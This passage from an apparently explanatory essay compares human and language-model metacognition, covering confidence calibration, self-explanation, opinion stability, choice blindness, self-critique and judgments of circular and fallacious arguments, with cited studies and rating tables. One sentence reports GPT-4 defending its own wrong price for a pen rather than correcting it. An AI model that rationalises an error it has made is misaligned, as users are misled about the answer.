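| 30 questions about a university | 4.84 → 4.28 | 6.39 → 6.62 | 1.57 → 3.58 | 1.08 → 1.50 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

People's estimates of their own scores clearly improved after the sketches, improved marginally after the university questions and did not improve after general trivia. Gemini's estimates got worse every time. On average, it identified fewer than one of the 20 sketches, but it predicted ten correct answers beforehand and estimated 14 afterwards. Claude Haiku's estimates improved on both sets of trivia, so Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* goes too far in reporting that only the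 people appeared able to adjust their expectations.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people use their experience of answering, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots have no such experience. A model's answer probabilities contain somewhat similar information, but the researchers used ordinary chat interfaces and didn't measure those probabilities.

A model may also become more confident once it has given an answer. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models were significantly less overconfident when asked for their confidence first and for the answer separately. Their confidence also varied with difficulty more like people's does. This fits the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

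People and models may reach similar levels of confidence in partly similar ways. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe a theory that people feel confident when the answers that come to mind agree with one another. Semantic confidence, the share of a model's sampled answers that agree, is a similar measure. But psychologists also think people's confidence depends on a second evaluation of the thinking behind an answer, and Steyvers and Peters doubt that models make one unless prompted.

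### Explaining and predicting one's own behaviour

People can report many of their current thoughts and feelings, but their explanations of their own behaviour are less reliable. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had affected them, nearly all said it had not.

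Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general theories about why anyone would act that way. They cited experiments in which outsiders read or heard about a situation and guessed how it would influence people. The guesses were similar to the explanations given by participants who had been in the situation, even when both were wrong. If participants had privileged access to the causes of their behaviour, they should have done better than the outsiders. Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage in models either.

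In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out another explanation for the stocking experiment. A shopper might look at the pairs from left to right and switch whenever the next pair seemed at least as good. She would tend to end up with the last pair, but she could truthfully deny choosing it for its position.

People can also predict their own behaviour too favourably. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported in 2000 that 83% of the students they surveyed expected to buy a daffodil at a charity sale, while the students expected only 56% of their peers to buy one. In fact, 43% did. Blandfort and Pawar's models likewise rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general.

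Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are paying attention to, what they feel and what they plan to do. People probably have a large advantage over models here. A person in pain usually reports it, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 usually failed to detect and name an injected concept, but the tasks are too different for a numerical comparison.

### How stable are people's opinions?

The political scientist Philip Converse analysed surveys that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In 1964, he reported that only about 65% of people took the same side in successive surveys, when 50% would have done so by chance. This is the rate we would expect if 30% of people had a fixed view and the rest answered at random (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65).

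On the question that best fitted Converse's theory, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If opinions had been changing gradually, we would expect less agreement after four years, though some respondents may still have changed their minds. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability. A person with a steady view might be unsure which option expresses it and so choose differently each time. Vague questions could make a model's answers inconsistent in the same way.

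Joon Sung Park and others (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans and gave them questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answers to 81% of the questions. AI agents based on the interviews matched 69% of the participants' original answers. Park and colleagues therefore scored the agents at 85% of the participants' own consistency, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement.

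In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' survey, two runs of the same model gave the same answer to 87% of the questions, so these models may be at least as consistent as people. But the people and models answered different questions, and surveys with more options give respondents more chances to answer inconsistently. People's opinions may also have changed during the two weeks, while the model did not change.

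People can even defend opinions they never expressed, which psychologists call choice blindness. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey of moral statements. After the participants had rated the statements, a concealed slip of paper reversed the meaning of two of them, so the ratings now expressed the opposite views. When discussing their answers with the researchers, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own. More than half argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

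GPT-4 did something similar when it defended its wrong price for the pen. In both cases, an answer already on record shaped the explanation that followed. But GPT-4 had given that answer itself, whereas the participants had originally given a different one, and many didn't notice the change.

Wording effects differ more between people and models. Lindia Tjuatja and others (2024) gave nine models pairs of survey questions that differ in ways known to affect people's answers, such as asking whether a government should "forbid" something or "not allow" it. The models' answers mostly didn't shift as people's do, especially after RLHF. The models also reacted to spelling mistakes that had little effect on people. Models therefore don't simply reproduce people's sensitivity to wording. Even when models and people have a similar bias, its strength can differ, as with the models that favoured inaction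 in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did.

*A Matter of Perspective(s)* (Aoyagui, Stemmler et al., 2025) compared how people and four models judged whether ambiguous situations were sexist. GPT-3 responded most like people, partly because its answers to the same scenario varied so much. It also cited personal experiences, sometimes as a woman. The human answers came from different people, while GPT-3 answered each scenario three times, so one model varied somewhat like a group of people, as the many-authors argument would predict. The later GPT models more often answered that it depended on the circumstances.

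### Judging one's own arguments

Models often leave a mistake in their own answers that they would correct in a user's message. Emmanuel Trouche and others (2016) found a similar difference in people. Their participants solved simple logic problems and explained their answers. They then saw what they believed were other participants' answers and arguments, and decided whether to change their minds. In one case, the researchers misreported the participant's earlier answer and presented their real answer and argument as somebody else's.

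Some participants noticed the trick. Among those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if the answer was wrong, so they weren't just being harsher on views they thought were someone else's. They could find real faults in their reasoning but had not looked for them when they knew it was their own.

People closely resemble models here, but the causes may be different. Hugo Mercier, one of the researchers, has argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and evaluating what they say. On this view, it makes sense to produce arguments with little effort and let other people criticize them. Tsui attributes the gap in models to example answers that rarely include corrections. Neither explanation would easily apply to the other case.

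Priyanka Kargupta and others (2025) compared how models and people reason, using solutions by 18 models and 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. According to *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, the people spent much more time thinking about their own thinking, were quicker to think in abstract terms, and reasoned more briefly. The models often rechecked claims they had already verified, and they used a narrower range of strategies on less structured problems, where a wider range would have helped.

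The models could use better strategies but often didn't without help. When prompted to use the kinds of thinking that had worked best on similar problems, some improved substantially, but others got worse almost as often. Weaker models were more likely to get worse. This suggests that many models have the necessary skills but are bad at judging when to use them.

However, people thinking aloud leave out steps they perform automatically, which could explain part of the difference in length. They may also say more about their strategies than usual because they have been asked to speak. A model's written reasoning may be incomplete too, so the study is a more direct comparison of what people and models express than of what they compute.

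### Circular arguments

People can recognise circular reasoning, at least when a speaker openly repeats a claim. Lance Rips (2002) asked people to judge short dialogues in which one speaker defended a claim to another. Participants were more likely to call the reasoning circular when the speaker repeated an earlier claim, and when the repetition occurred in the same line of support. Basing the claim on information that both speakers accepted had little effect on this judgement, but it did affect whether participants found the argument reasonable.

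Circular explanations are harder to reject when they include technical detail. Deena Weisberg and others (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, where the bad ones mostly restated the finding. One finding was that people tend to overestimate how many others know a fact they know, and the bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added irrelevant information about the brain.

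People with no training in neuroscience generally found the circular explanations unsatisfying, but rated them close to neutral when they mentioned the brain. Students in a neuroscience course were also more satisfied with bad explanations that mentioned the brain, but experts were not. The model graders that gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting may have a similar weakness, although the effect was not specific to circular proofs.

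Not every argument that looks circular is worthless. Ulrike Hahn (2011) used the mathematics of probability to defend some of them. A physicist might argue that electrons exist because they leave tracks in a detector, even though interpreting the marks as electron tracks seems to assume that electrons exist. Suppose the physicist starts with a 50% belief in electrons. If the marks would appear 80% of the time if electrons exist and 10% of the time if they don't, then seeing them raises the belief to

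(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

The argument works because the marks are much less likely if there are no electrons. An argument whose only premise restates its conclusion can't make anyone more confident in that conclusion. A good test of models would therefore include both kinds of argument, so that a model couldn't do well by rejecting every argument that looks circular.

None of these three studies tested models. The human volunteer in Song and colleagues' benchmark checked for returns to an earlier step but not for begging the question.

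### Other fallacies

*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on eight other fallacies, such as false dilemmas and appeals to tradition, in a larger experiment. In it, 505 people each rated the logic of 32 online comments from 1 to 5, and half of the comments were fallacious. One comment argued that because fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, people should stick to that tradition.

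The comments were all the work of people with AI assistance, but the researchers told different groups that the author was a person, an AI system or one of two combinations of both, or gave no information. Three models rated the same comments with the same labels:

| Rater | Fallacious comments | Sound comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People given no label | 2.40 | 3.84 | 1.44 |
| People told that a person was the author | 3.35 | 3.84 | 0.49 |
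| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 | 3.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 3.38 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.19 | 2.85 | 0.66 |

The figure of 3.84 is people's average across all five groups, because the labels barely affected their ratings of sound comments. Without a label, people separated fallacious comments from sound ones more clearly than any of the three models did. When they believed a person had written the comments, they did worse than all three models. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label.

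People and models also missed different faults. People were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations, while the models were lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. A model that had only copied people's judgements would be more likely to miss the same faults.

Some evidence suggests that models' logical errors become more human-like as the models improve. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2026) gave 38 models 383 logic problems and used a theory of human reasoning to predict which wrong conclusions people would draw. For example, suppose that either Jane is at home and reading, or Mark is outside and digging, and we then learn that Jane is at home. It doesn't follow that she is reading, though it is tempting to conclude that she is. She could be at home asleep while Mark is outside digging.

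Among models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, a larger share of errors matched the theory's predictions. The correlation was modest, at 0.36. Accuracy on the problems did not correlate with the ratings, so human-like errors seem to have replaced other kinds. Reversing the order of the premises reduced these errors in many models, as it does in people.

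This is the best evidence here that more capable models may reason more like people. It doesn't show which stage of training is responsible, because those models probably differed from the others in both pretraining and post-training.

### Unequal conditions

Comparisons between people and models often favour one side. Cash and colleagues compared ordinary online participants with chatbots that companies had selected for release, and suggest that human experts might be a fairer comparison. People also had only 15 seconds to identify each sketch, a limit that matters little for a model.

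Participants earned small amounts for accuracy, typically one cent for each right answer and ten cents for a good estimate of their score. Larger incentives might not improve calibration much. In a classroom experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, students whose confidence scores counted towards their grade claimed certainty in 90% of their responses, compared with 77% for other students. The first group's calibration appeared worse, although there were too few responses below certainty to be sure.

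Memory can help either people or models. Within a conversation, a model has an exact record of its earlier answers, while a person has to remember them. If the test is repeated two weeks later, the person may remember some answers, but a model in a new conversation has no record of them.

Having a hundred conversations with one chatbot is more like interviewing the same person a hundred times than interviewing a hundred different people. The conversations can measure that chatbot's behaviour precisely, but they provide little evidence of how much models differ from one another.

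### Why similarity doesn't identify the cause

A model may resemble people because it learned from their writing, but other causes can produce the same pattern. Michael and colleagues point out that a noisy link between confidence and accuracy is enough to produce the hard–easy effect. If accuracy is 55% on hard questions and 95% on easy ones, and confidence moves only half as far from the midpoint of 75%, then confidence will be 65% on the hard questions and 85% on the easy ones. The result is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, whether the answers come from a person or from a program that has never processed human text.

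Human biases can also enter after pretraining. Steyvers and Peters note that people tend to prefer answers that don't express uncertainty, a preference that training may pass on to models. The resulting overconfidence would resemble people's, but it would come from human ratings of answers rather than from the pretraining text.

Differences between models and people don't rule out pretraining as a cause. For instance, the many-authors argument predicts that a base model will be less consistent than any one person.
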